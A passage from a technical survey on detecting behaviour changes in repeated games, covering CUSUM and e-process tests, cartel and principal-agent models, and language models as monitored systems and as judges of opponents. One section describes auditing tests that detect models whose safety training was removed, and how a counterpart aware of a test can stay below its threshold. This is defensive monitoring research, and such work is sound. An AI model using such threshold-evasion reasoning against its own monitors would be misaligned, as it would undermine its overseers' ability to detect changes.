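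They compared three detectors that saw only the payoff from each episode and used the same statistical test, which compares the distribution of the latest ten values with that of slightly earlier ones. The first detector applied the test to the raw payoffs and the second to an average of the last eight payoffs. The third, their own method, applied it to a running measure of how sharply that average was changing. The table gives averages over three training runs.

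| Signal tested | Delay after the change | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw payoffs | 18,424 episodes, in the only run that detected it | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed payoffs | 104 episodes | 298 | 286 |
| Changes in the smoothed payoffs | 251 episodes | 11 | 11 |

The detector with a delay of 104 episodes raised 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67. If those alarms came at random, the average wait for the next one from any episode would be about 67 episodes. The delay is therefore no evidence that the detector responded to the change, and its alarms were no more frequent afterwards. The third detector raised an alarm about once in 1,900 episodes before the change, so a wait of 251 episodes or less would happen by chance in about one run in eight. It probably did respond, although there were only three runs and the delays varied widely.

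The second detector raises false alarms because successive averages of eight episodes share seven episodes, so a brief run of good luck looks like a lasting shift. If the observations were independent, its test would give a false alarm in 2 of every 10,000 checks, or about four in 20,000 episodes.

When the researchers changed the colours of the landmarks instead of the rule, they saw a similar pattern, with delays of 52 episodes for smoothed payoffs and 262 for their own method. That method was sensitive to its settings. Giving recent changes less weight cut the delay to 142 episodes but raised early alarms from 8 to 44. Giving all the weight to the latest change made the detector miss the shift in all three runs. The researchers chose the final settings to balance delay against false alarms, so the reported results may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

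In both experiments the task changed, but the speaker and the listener had the same goal before and after episode 20,000. An agent that watches only its payoffs can't distinguish a new rule from a partner that has turned against it or one that is still learning. It would have to look at the partner's moves before blaming the partner.

### Adjusting instead of starting again

After an alarm, MDP-CL and DriftER go back to exploring, which loses points if the alarm is false. An agent that plays at random for 25 rounds against a loyal tit-for-tat player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, so it loses about 19 points. For this loss, the formula in the section on costs gives a CUSUM threshold of about 8.6, compared with 7.0 when the response to an alarm is two rounds of mutual defection.

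An agent can avoid some of this loss by adjusting its policy instead of replacing it. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (Shi, Shishika and Wang, October 2026) describes a way to do this when one or a few numbers can express the other agent's behaviour. The method uses data gathered before the change to estimate the rate at which the best policy varies with those numbers. It then multiplies this rate by the size of the change and corrects the old policy by the result.

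The method was tested in a pursuit game on a grid, where two attackers, one secretly holding a key, tried to get past a defender. The number measured how far the defender relied on its guess about who had the key. Before any new training, the corrected policy scored 0.21 to 0.66 points higher than the old one in all six changes tested. With further training, the advantage lasted in some cases and shrank in others. Both transferred policies did better than one trained from scratch with the same amount of practice.

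The method includes no detector. Shi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the old and new values of the number or can identify them. To use the method, an agent would need a test that estimates how far the counterpart's behaviour has moved, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the correction. The correction is also a straight-line approximation, which is most accurate for small changes, so it is better suited to gradual drift as the counterpart learns than to a complete change of strategy.

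## Counterparts who know they are being tested

The programs in the last section faced counterparts that changed for reasons unrelated to the test. A counterpart that knows the rule can take it into account, so the threshold affects both what the counterpart does and how soon the player notices a change. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, at first mainly for cartels and for people who act on someone else's behalf.

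### Punishing a partner known to be innocent

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep the price high. Each firm would gain by secretly producing more than its share. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which also falls when demand happens to be weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns to its ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods before colluding again.

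In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work this out because it knows the others' costs and incentives. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand was the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without risk, and restraint would no longer be in any firm's interest. These firms act even though they are sure that nobody has switched, whereas the player with a mild response in the section on costs acted when it was about two-thirds sure of a switch.

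The same logic applies to the running example. Suppose the player answers every defection with M rounds of mutual defection and then cooperates again. For a counterpart that cares about later rounds as much as the present one, Green and Porter's formula for a firm's profit reduces to

average payoff = P + (C − P) / (1 + M × F)

where P is the payoff in a punishment round, C is the average payoff in any other round, and F is the chance that such a round sets off a punishment. P is 1. A loyal counterpart that defects by accident in 5% of rounds has C = 3.1 and F = 5%. One that always defects has C = 5 and F = 100%.

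| Punishment rounds after each defection | Loyal counterpart's average | Constant defector's average | Player's average with a loyal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 5.00 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 2.33 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 1.80 | 2.54 |

With one round of punishment, the counterpart earns the same whether it stays loyal or defects deliberately. With two, it earns more by staying loyal than by deliberately defecting at any rate above 5%. The two-round punishment lowers the player's score by 0.17 points a round, and if the counterpart stays loyal, every punishment responds to an accidental defection.

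Green and Porter describe an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars of ten weeks. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average, so there is about one war a year. They report that estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s were close to these figures. A change-point test on such a price record would find the start and end of each war. In this model, the wars help keep the cartel together. Earlier economists had read them as the cartel's collapse, and some concluded that regulators had no need to step in.

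The firms can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, worked out the trigger price and punishment length that earn the cartel the most. With these settings, the firms generally produce more than would maximise their joint profit in a single period, giving up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. The best output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes more random. Similarly, when the record in a repeated game is noisy, the players can settle for a less ambitious form of cooperation that leaves less to gain by defecting.

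### What a known test lets through

Punishing every defection loses a loyal pair many points because accidental defections are common. The CUSUM with a threshold of 6.91 raises a false alarm against a loyal counterpart only about once in 4,800 rounds. A counterpart that switches to 50% defections gains about 0.9 points a round for the 8.4 rounds before the alarm, or 7.6 points. Four rounds of mutual defection take away 8.4 points, which is enough to deter that switch, and a loyal pair loses far fewer points than if every defection were punished.

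A counterpart that knows the test can keep track of the sum and, instead of switching to 50%, defect at just below the break-even rate of 21.8% without ever causing an alarm. The player would then average about 2.35 points a round instead of 2.85. Against such a counterpart, the break-even rate is in effect the amount of defection the player accepts, so the player should set it according to how large a loss it can tolerate. The CUSUM designed for a switch to 15% has a break-even rate of 9.2%, which would leave the player with about 2.72 points a round.

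A quota makes the accepted amount explicit. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) studied a principal who pays an agent and sees only whether each period ends in success or failure, not how hard the agent tried. The principal pays the agreed wage for R periods and then reviews the results. The agent passes with at least Râ − B successes, where â is the success rate expected from the agreed effort and B is a margin for bad luck. If the agent fails, both sides act in their short-run interest for M periods before a new review begins.

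In the running example, a review might cover 100 rounds with a margin of 5, so the counterpart passes if it defects at most 10 times. A loyal counterpart fails 1.1% of these reviews. Radner makes the margin grow more slowly than the review length R, in proportion to R raised to a power between ½ and 1. With a power of 0.6, a review of 10,000 rounds has a margin of 79. The margin falls from 5% of rounds to 0.8%, but loyal counterparts fail less often because the margin grows about sixteenfold while the typical variation in the number of accidents grows only tenfold.

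Long reviews work only if the parties are patient. Patience is measured by the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. Radner proved that review strategies can bring both parties' payoffs arbitrarily close to those of full cooperation as their discount factors approach 1.

The agent can see how the review is going, which weakens the scheme. A counterpart with only two defections by round 92 can defect in all eight remaining rounds and still pass. One with 11 defections by round 60 will fail whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate for the other 40. Radner suggested paying the agent a share of any successes above the quota and setting longer penalties for larger shortfalls, but did not know whether these changes would make the scheme as efficient as possible.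 The principal may also be tempted to break off a review when the agent has done well early and could slack off, so in Radner's equilibrium the agent punishes the principal for stopping the agreed payments.

The principal could instead hide the score. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compared games in which everyone sees the noisy evidence with games in which only a mediator sees it and privately tells each player what to do next. Hiding the evidence can help, because players who don't know the score have fewer ways to exploit it. But judging many rounds together, as a review does, has two effects that almost cancel. The verdict becomes more accurate, but it must also carry a larger reward or punishment to have the same influence on a single move.

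When each player has a finite number of moves and everyone sees the evidence, the loss compared with full cooperation shrinks in proportion to √(1 − β) as the discount factor β approaches 1. Up to a constant multiple, secrecy reduces this loss by at most a factor of √ln(1/(1 − β)), which is about 2.1 at β = 0.99 and 3.0 at β = 0.9999.

The result assumes that the evidence can show who deviated and that a punishment can shift future payoffs from one player to another. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that earlier papers found large gains from secrecy in settings where such transfers were impossible. Mutual defection hurts both sides, so a pair with no other punishment may have more to gain from secrecy than this result suggests. Asking the counterpart to cooperate while the player defects once, as described in the section on costs, is one such transfer.

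### Test, then punish

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) built the statistical test into the players' strategy. N players agree on a probability for each possible move, such as defecting in 5% of rounds, and every player sees all the moves. They test one another continually and switch permanently to punishment as soon as any test raises an alarm. *Test-then-Punish* cites financial audits and the monitoring of athletes' blood values as existing examples of sanctions based on accumulated statistical evidence.

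The test is an e-process, the measure of evidence introduced in the section on the CUSUM. Before each round, the players estimate the counterpart's probability of making each move from its past frequencies. If it has made a move n times in t rounds and has K moves to choose from, the estimate is (n + 1)/(t + K). With two moves, this matches the forecast in the Bayesian example with unknown defection rates. After the counterpart moves, the players divide the estimated probability of that move by its agreed probability and multiply the running total by the result. They raise the alarm when the total reaches N/γ, where γ is the largest acceptable chance of ever punishing a group in which everyone is loyal.

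With two players and γ = 5%, the alarm level is 40. The table follows a counterpart that should defect in 5% of rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | D | C | D | D |
| Estimated probability of that move | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Agreed probability | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running total | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 421 |

The alarm comes in round four. If the counterpart keeps to the agreement, the chance that its total ever reaches N/γ is at most γ/N, so the chance of a false alarm about any of the N players is at most γ. Unlike the CUSUM, the test doesn't need a guess about the new defection rate, because it estimates that rate from the moves.

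The test also counts too few defections as a departure. A counterpart that cooperated in every round would set off the alarm after 173 rounds, because about nine accidental defections are expected by then under the agreement. Players who care only about excess defections would need a one-sided test, such as the gambler's first account.

### How patient the players must be

The threat of punishment deters only if the players care enough about the rounds after the alarm. Suppose both players in the running example intend to cooperate, but each defects by accident 5% of the time. Dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. Each player then gets an average of 0.59 a round from cooperation, compared with 0.2 from mutual defection and 1 from defecting alone.

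A counterpart that deviates earns at most 1 a round until the alarm and 0.2 afterwards. If the alarm takes τ rounds on average, its discounted average payoff is at most 1 − 0.8 × β^τ. A loyal player gets at least 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.56, because a false alarm ends cooperation in at most 5% of games. Loyalty is therefore at least as good as deviating when β^τ is at least 0.55. Under perfect monitoring, where a deviation is visible at once and false alarms never happen, the condition is β ≥ (1 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.51.

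| Average rounds until detection | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Expected length of a game with that chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 0.51 | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 0.942 | 17 rounds |
| 100 | 0.994 | 167 rounds |

Slow detection therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, as well as letting losses build up. The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes the deviator earns the highest possible payoff in every round before the alarm. Defecting half the time against a cooperator with a 5% accident rate earns 0.765 rather than 1. If detection takes 10 rounds, a discount factor of 0.90 is enough to deter this strategy.

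Capitaine and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average detection time. If the deviation moves a probability of ε from one set of moves to another, the limit is 10 ln(1/γ)/ε² plus a second term that grows as 1/ε⁵ and contains an unspecified constant. For a move from 5% to 50% defections, ε is 0.45, and the first term alone is 148 rounds. When the counterpart defects in every second round from the start, the test raises the alarm after about six rounds. The limit guarantees a finite average detection time, but it is too loose for setting a threshold.

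The equilibrium is approximate, in that no player can gain more than ε + γ by switching to a different fixed defection rate. With ε = 0.45 this bound is uninformative, because the gain can never exceed 0.41. With ε = 0.1, which covers a move from 5% to 15%, the gain is at most 0.15. The first term of the limit is then about 3,000 rounds, and the required discount factor is 0.9998.

### Credit for past loyalty

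The limit on detection time applies only to a counterpart that deviates from the first round onward and keeps to one new set of probabilities. Capitaine and colleagues accept this restriction because no test can detect every possible deviation well.

Like any single e-process, this one is slow to detect a late change. After 100 rounds in which the counterpart defects at exactly the agreed rate of 5%, the running total has fallen to about 0.055, and the estimated defection rate moves only slowly away from 5%. If the counterpart then switches to 50%, the alarm takes about 23 rounds instead of six. After 1,000 such rounds, it takes nearly 70. Because of this delay, the strategy is not subgame perfect, meaning that following it is not best after every possible history. A player whose history strongly suggests loyalty can deviate for some time before the others notice.

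In the second version of the strategy, the players divide the game into blocks of L rounds and judge each block separately when it ends. They compare the share of each move in that block with its agreed probability and add up the absolute differences. If the total reaches a fixed limit, they punish forever. With blocks of 100 rounds and a limit of 0.12, a counterpart triggers punishment if it defects 11 or more times in a block, as in the review described above.

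This version covers every kind of deviation, including one that adapts to the record. It limits what an undetected deviator can gain, so it doesn't need to detect every deviation. In the example, a counterpart can defect 10 times in a block instead of the expected five, which earns it about 0.1 extra points a round. It can earn slightly more if it discounts the future and defects early in the block. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the strategy is approximately subgame perfect, except after histories that are unlikely when everyone is loyal.

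In exchange, the players give up the lifetime limit on false alarms. Each block can raise a new false alarm, and if the agreed behaviour includes any randomness, a loyal group is certain to end up in permanent punishment. In the example, about half of loyal pairs would be permanently punished within 30 blocks, or 3,000 rounds. Longer blocks delay this. The paper's formula requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds and a discount factor within six billionths of 1 to bring all the errors down to ε = 0.1.

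Capitaine and colleagues recommend the first version when players dislike risk or care about fairness, and the second when players need protection against a counterpart that plans its deviations. In both, the punishment lasts forever, whereas it is temporary in the models of Green and Porter and of Radner.

### A learner under the same rules

Both versions treat drift from learning as a deviation, because they test whether the counterpart keeps to the agreed probabilities in every round, and a learner doesn't. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover learners. The limit on detection time doesn't apply to them either, because a learner has no fixed new defection rate.

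Against a player who always cooperates, the multiplicative-weights learner from the section on drift will have defected about 14 times by round 100. The e-process reaches 40 at about that point, when the learner defects in roughly 28% of rounds. Under the batch version, the learner would probably fail its first review.

Permanent punishment then achieves little, because this learner responds only to the payoffs of the round just played. The threat works on a counterpart that thinks ahead. Defection earns the learner 2 points more than cooperation while the player cooperates, and 1 point more once the player defects. Punishment therefore slows the rise in its defection rate without reversing it, and the player loses the cooperation that remained. A learner that takes later rounds into account could respond to the threat, but only after learning, by being punished or in some other way, that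 punishment follows defection.

The player could allow for learning by accepting any defection rate up to 15%, as in the tolerant CUSUM described earlier. But a counterpart that plans ahead would then defect at the full 15%, and the player would lose 0.3 points a round. A player who can't tell a learner from a strategic counterpart therefore has to choose between accepting that loss and sometimes punishing a learner to no effect.

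### Games between a detector and a hidden adversary

In some cases, the player only wants to stop losses to someone who may not exist, rather than keep a partner honest. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) studies the theft of amounts too small to notice one at a time. An account holder watches a balance that fluctuates at random and doesn't know whether a thief is also drawing on it. At any time, they can pay a fixed cost M to shut out any thief.

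The account holder's best rule is to keep updating the probability that a thief exists and to pay M when that probability reaches a threshold. Any thief weighs the gain from stealing more now against the risk of being discovered sooner. To calculate the probability, the account holder must assume how fast a thief would steal, and in equilibrium that assumption is correct.

This rule works as long as M is at most √π/(2√r), where r is the rate at which both sides discount the future. If the balance typically varies by one unit a day and r is 1% a day, the limit is 8.9 units. When shutting out the thief costs more than that, Ekström and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the account holder randomises, so the timing of the account holder's action no longer depends on the record alone. They acknowledge that the model is stylised. The thief is either present from the start or never appears,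 so there is no change point, and the account holder can respond only by stopping the game.

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) does include a change point. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator, such as a map service that recommends routes to drivers, draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately recommends a move to each player. Following the advice is best for each player as long as the others follow it. At some unknown round, an adversary takes over the mediator and starts sending advice that lowers one player's payoffs. That player sees only its own payoffs.

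The player applies the generalised likelihood ratio test to its payoffs, using a family of alternative distributions that shift probability towards low payoffs by different amounts. The family leaves out shifts that would reduce its average payoff by less than a chosen minimum per round. In practice, the player runs one ordinary CUSUM for the mildest shift in the family and also checks whether its latest payoffs, summed over windows of several lengths, have fallen too low. The adversary weighs the damage it does in each round against the risk of earlier detection.

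Kazari and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for false alarms grows very large, this rule gives the player the lowest loss it can guarantee against any shift in the family. The proof doesn't cover an adversary that knows the rule and chooses a shift outside the family. In their simulations, the rule limited the damage from randomly chosen shifts outside the family. Detection delay grew with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as it does for the CUSUM.

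One of their examples was a game with an expected payoff of 6.08 points a round, in which the player wanted to detect losses of at least 0.5 points a round. With one false alarm in 50,000 rounds, detection took about 500 rounds and the damage was about 250 points, or about 8% of the player's expected total over those rounds. An adversary that did less than 0.5 points of damage a round might escape detection, but it would take less than 250 points in 500 rounds. The player can therefore choose the minimum loss to detect by dividing the total loss it can bear by the number of rounds it expects to play. This limit on slow damage doesn't depend on what the adversary knows.

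### Two agents that test each other

In most of these models only one side runs a test. Suppose instead that both agents in the running example are loyal, each defects by accident in 5% of rounds, and each runs the CUSUM on the other with a threshold of 6.91. Each raises a false alarm about once in 4,800 rounds, so the pair has one about once in 2,400. After an alarm, the agent that raised it defects for four rounds, the number that deters a switch to 50% defection, then resets its sum to zero and cooperates again.

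Three defections in a row are just enough to reach the threshold. If there are no further accidents, a single false alarm by the first agent has the following effect.

| Rounds after the false alarm | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Defects as punishment | Cooperates, and its sum reaches the threshold in round 3 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects as punishment |
| 5–7 | Cooperates, and its sum reaches the threshold in round 7 | Defects |
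| 8–10 | Defects as punishment | Cooperates, and its sum reaches the threshold in round 10 |

From round 8 the pattern repeats, a slower version of the alternating defections between two tit-for-tat players. Only the first alarm was false. Every later alarm correctly detects that the counterpart has switched from cooperating to defecting. Each agent averages 2.29 points a round, instead of the 2.95 that two loyal agents with accidents normally earn. With punishments of 20 rounds, the average falls to 1.39.

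The feud can end by accident. The first agent's next alarm requires the second agent to defect in every round from 5 to 7. If intended defections fail as often as intended cooperations, there is a 14% chance that the second agent cooperates by mistake in at least one of those rounds.

A false alarm therefore loses many more points than the punishment alone would. Four rounds of mutual defection lose about 8 points, but a feud of 200 rounds loses about 130. Using the larger loss in the formula from the section on costs raises the best threshold from 7.7 to 10.5.

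A higher threshold makes feuds rarer but doesn't prevent them. To deter a switch to 50%, the punishment has to take away what the counterpart gained before the alarm, which requires about 0.52h rounds of mutual defection at a threshold of h. The counterpart's own test raises an alarm after about 0.43h rounds of uninterrupted defection. Both lengths grow in proportion to h, so at any threshold a punishment long enough to deter the switch also sets off the counterpart's alarm. At a threshold of 6.91, a two-round punishment would avoid the alarm but leave the switch profitable.

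The agents can avoid the feud if each also runs the other's test on its own moves. The second agent can then see that its own accidents carried the first agent's sum to the threshold, and that four rounds of punishment will follow. It therefore expects defection in those rounds and doesn't count it as evidence of a switch. If both agents defect for four rounds and resume cooperating together, each loses about 8 points to the false alarm.

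This solution requires a record that both agents can see. Green and Porter make this a condition of their model because all firms must know at the same time whether the industry is colluding or in a price war. The players in the model of Capitaine and colleagues share a public record and the same tests, so they switch to punishment together. If each agent sees a slightly different record, perhaps because it sometimes misreads a move, neither can calculate the other's sum exactly. Capitaine and colleagues leave this case to future work and cite earlier theorists who handled it in several ways, including letting the players communicate.

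An agent could, for instance, announce each alarm along with the moves that caused it and the round in which the punishment will end. This would also help a disloyal counterpart work out the alarm threshold. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result suggests that patient players lose little by being this open, provided that the punishment can compensate the injured side instead of only hurting both.

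## Language models as the watched and as the watchers

The company that runs a language model may replace it with a newer version, train it further or reword its instructions, often without an announcement. Xie argues that anyone who deploys such a model should ask whether its behaviour has changed, as well as whether each answer is good. Language models also negotiate and play repeated games, where they have to judge whether a counterpart has changed. Researchers have measured false alarms carefully when language models are being monitored, but hardly at all when the models do the judging.

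### Baselines from outside the record

Companies often monitor a chatbot by having a second language model, called the judge, score its answers. When the average score falls, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with 200 "anchors", which are answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge scores one anchor again. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move relative to the human scores, the judge has changed.

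The evidence goes into e-processes, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Li ran one for each direction of change, stricter or more lenient, in each scoring criterion, such as helpfulness. With five criteria, ten e-processes share a false-alarm limit of 10%, so each gets 1% and must reach a value of 100 before it raises an alarm.

Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition, with the judge changing at item 300. The first change replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly gave slightly higher scores. The second kept the same model but made its prompt stricter. The third artificially lowered the scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li also ran two other tests on the same anchors. The rolling test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every anchor. Page–Hinkley is closely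 related to the CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams. The last three columns give the share of runs that detected the change and the median delay in items.

| Test | Material | Unchanged streams with an alarm | Newer judge | Stricter prompt | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | Chatbot answers | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
| Rolling test | Chatbot answers | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
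| Page–Hinkley | Chatbot answers | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |
| E-process | Summaries | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 | 100%, 140 |
| Rolling test | Summaries | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 | 83%, 50 |
| Page–Hinkley | Summaries | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 | 100%, 165 |

The rolling test has the shortest delays, but its detection rate is the same for all three changes. On the chatbot answers, 16 of the 60 runs had already raised a false alarm before the judge changed, and the other 44 make up the 73% detection rate. If nothing had changed, about 29 of those 44 would still have raised an alarm by the end. The short delays suggest that the test responds to real changes, but a team that received its alarms could not tell which ones to act on. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms, but on chatbot answers it detected the newer judge in only 8% of runs, the same as its false-alarm rate.

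A stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, so a separate test on those scores may attribute the fall to the chatbot before the anchors reveal the cause. Li's rule therefore attributes the fall to the chatbot only if the anchors raise no alarm within a guard period after the chatbot's alarm. When only the judge's prompt had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the fall to the chatbot in 10 of 60 runs with a guard period of 50 items and in 3 of 60 with 300. With too few anchors (50, re-scored at every twentieth item), a short guard period and the artificial drop, it did so in 48 of 60. The anchor test has to be fast enough to raise its alarm before the guard period ends. The anchors may also stop being a good reference for the judge if people's standards change, because the human scores would then be out of date.

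The owner of a model can also keep the old version as a baseline. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the old and new versions the same prompts and scores each answer for a behaviour such as toxicity. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained on the earlier scores bets on how the two versions' next scores will differ. The alarm sounds when one coin has become 20, as with the gambler's first account.

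The test also has a tolerance, ε, and divides the account by e^ε after each prompt. With ε at zero, any lasting difference will eventually raise an alarm if the network learns well enough. With ε at 0.01, the account loses about 1% at each prompt, or 63% over 100 prompts, so a difference has to add more than that to raise an alarm. This applies the idea of a relevant change to a model's whole distribution of scores. The test can also miss a change slightly larger than the tolerance, because gains and losses of equal size don't cancel. An account that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends with 99% of what it had.

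Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models by further training, saving ten altered versions of each. With ε at zero, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. A company that keeps training its model expects some change and needs a larger ε, while a regulator checking that a model is still the certified one may want to allow no change. To see what different amounts of change look like, the researchers also measured how far seven variants of Llama 3 were from the original, including five trained on ordinary tasks and one uncensored. A company could set ε just above the distance of the variants it considers harmless.

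A player in a repeated game has no old copy of its counterpart to test on today's move, so it has to build any baseline from the record of past play.

### One stream and a short reference period

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, designed a test for a single stream of text or images. It needs only a small sample of normal behaviour, which was 30 examples in their experiments. The gambler in the running example always bets on the same change, from 5% defections to 50%. In this test the gambler can choose a new bet after every observation:

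1. Use the record so far to guess when the stream changed and what is different.
2. Choose a score that would be high after such a change and low before it.
3. Score the next observation and subtract the average score of the 30 normal examples.
4. Increase the accounts if the result is positive and reduce them if it is negative, then open a new account with one coin.

The alarm sounds when the total in all the accounts reaches the threshold, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Every bet precedes the observation that settles it, which avoids the extra false alarms that would come from searching the record for an odd pattern and then testing the same record. The guarantee on the average run length is approximate, because 30 examples give only an estimate of the normal average. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as the sample grows, and in their simulations 30 examples were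 enough.

In one version, a language model proposes the bets as yes-or-no questions. In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%, and the model arrived at questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. This version detected the change sooner than the fixed tests, including one that had a description of the right topic from the start.

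Zhou and colleagues also tested notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors in a rheumatology department, from the 60 days before and after a known update. The adaptive tests again beat the fixed ones, though a version without the questions detected the change faster because the update had altered the notes in many ways at once. The questions showed that doctors now spent less effort restructuring drafts and deleting irrelevant material, and many of the department's rheumatologists agreed that the notes had improved. The alarm was correct even though the change was an improvement. A test that looks for any change would also raise an alarm when a player's counterpart starts to make fewer mistakes.

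These methods assume that behaviour was steady while someone collected the normal examples. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes 100-turn conversations in which the models' behaviour was never steady. In every turn the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy also fell sharply in conversations where the questions did not get harder. In those conversations, it stayed above 80% when the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript.

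These are fairly old models, and even the hardest questions were too easy for the study's design to work with a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, so current models may not collapse in the same way. But the same detection problem would arise with any counterpart whose behaviour changes fastest at the start, as a learner's often does.

Şenol set each detector's threshold using conversations with no scheduled change in difficulty, aiming for an alarm in at most 5% of them. Accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, so most detectors that tracked accuracy had no threshold that met the target. Signals that don't require the correct answer were no better. When GPT-4o-mini tried the same question several times, the similarity between the texts of its reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, so a test for growing variation in the reasoning would have missed the drop. Agreement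 between the answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the drop in accuracy.

Even without the collapse, one conversation contained too little evidence. In simulations that started at 80% accuracy, a detector had an 80% chance of noticing a drop within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Pooling suits language models because an update affects every copy at once. An agent that deals with many copies of one model can combine their records, as the nuclear inspectors did when a loss was spread over many vessels.

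### Language models judging a counterpart

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured how well Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B weigh an opponent's moves. The models played repeated games against an opponent that was one of two types, each choosing its moves with fixed probabilities stated in the prompt. The correct update after each move is therefore the log-likelihood ratio, the same score that a CUSUM adds. To find the update a model actually made, they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates from the language model's internal activations how probable each type seemed to it.

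In the early rounds, Llama's updates were about the right size on average. Later they became too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. The correct updates don't shrink, because when both sets of probabilities are known, a defection in round 50 is as informative as one in round 1. If a player in the running example gave every move half its proper weight, it would need about 17 rounds instead of 8.3 to detect the switch to 50% defections at the same threshold.

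Part of the shrinkage may be reasonable. The researchers' standard prompt for repeated games told the models that players may adapt their strategies, although these opponents never did. A player that expects occasional switches, like the Bayesian one described earlier, makes somewhat smaller net updates. The experiment also contained no real change, so we can only infer from it that the models would be slow to detect one after a long steady period. People in Massey and Wu's laboratory experiment also gave too little weight to strong evidence, but that experiment varied the hazard and the strength of the evidence, not the length of play.

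A model can also estimate its opponent well and still play badly. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Judging a model by its moves alone could therefore make it seem to recognise a change later than it does.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that models its counterpart by averaging the counterpart's behaviour over the whole history, which dilutes recent evidence. If a counterpart defects in 5% of 100 rounds and then in 50% of the next 20, the average defection rate is only 12.5%. The paper argues that the agent can still adapt to a counterpart whose policy varies.

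Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured the probability that a model gave to each of five possible opponents, repeating the measurement after each sentence of its reasoning. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 50 prisoner's dilemma games against each opponent. Each game had 30 rounds and the payoffs of the running example, and the model could see only the last ten rounds.

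Reasoning helped the model choose the best move against four of the opponents, but not against tit for tat. The model identified tit for tat in 49% of rounds before reasoning and 51% after, but its probability of cooperating, which was the best move, fell from 71% to 35%. The model also did worse as the game went on.

| Against tit for tat | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to tit for tat | 56% | 43% |
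| Average probability of defecting | 55% | 73% |

In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's reasoning ended with the wrong opponent, the model had considered the right one earlier and abandoned it.

Part of the cause was shadowing, the effect described earlier. Once the model kept defecting, tit for tat looked the same as a constant defector. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-round history can fit several types of opponent equally well, so some of these misjudgements were not mistakes of inference. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once. Given the prompt's 70% chance of another round after each one, a single cooperation loses 1 point against a constant defector and gains about 3.7 points against tit for tat, provided the model then keeps cooperating. The test is therefore worthwhile if the probability of tit for tat is above about 21%.

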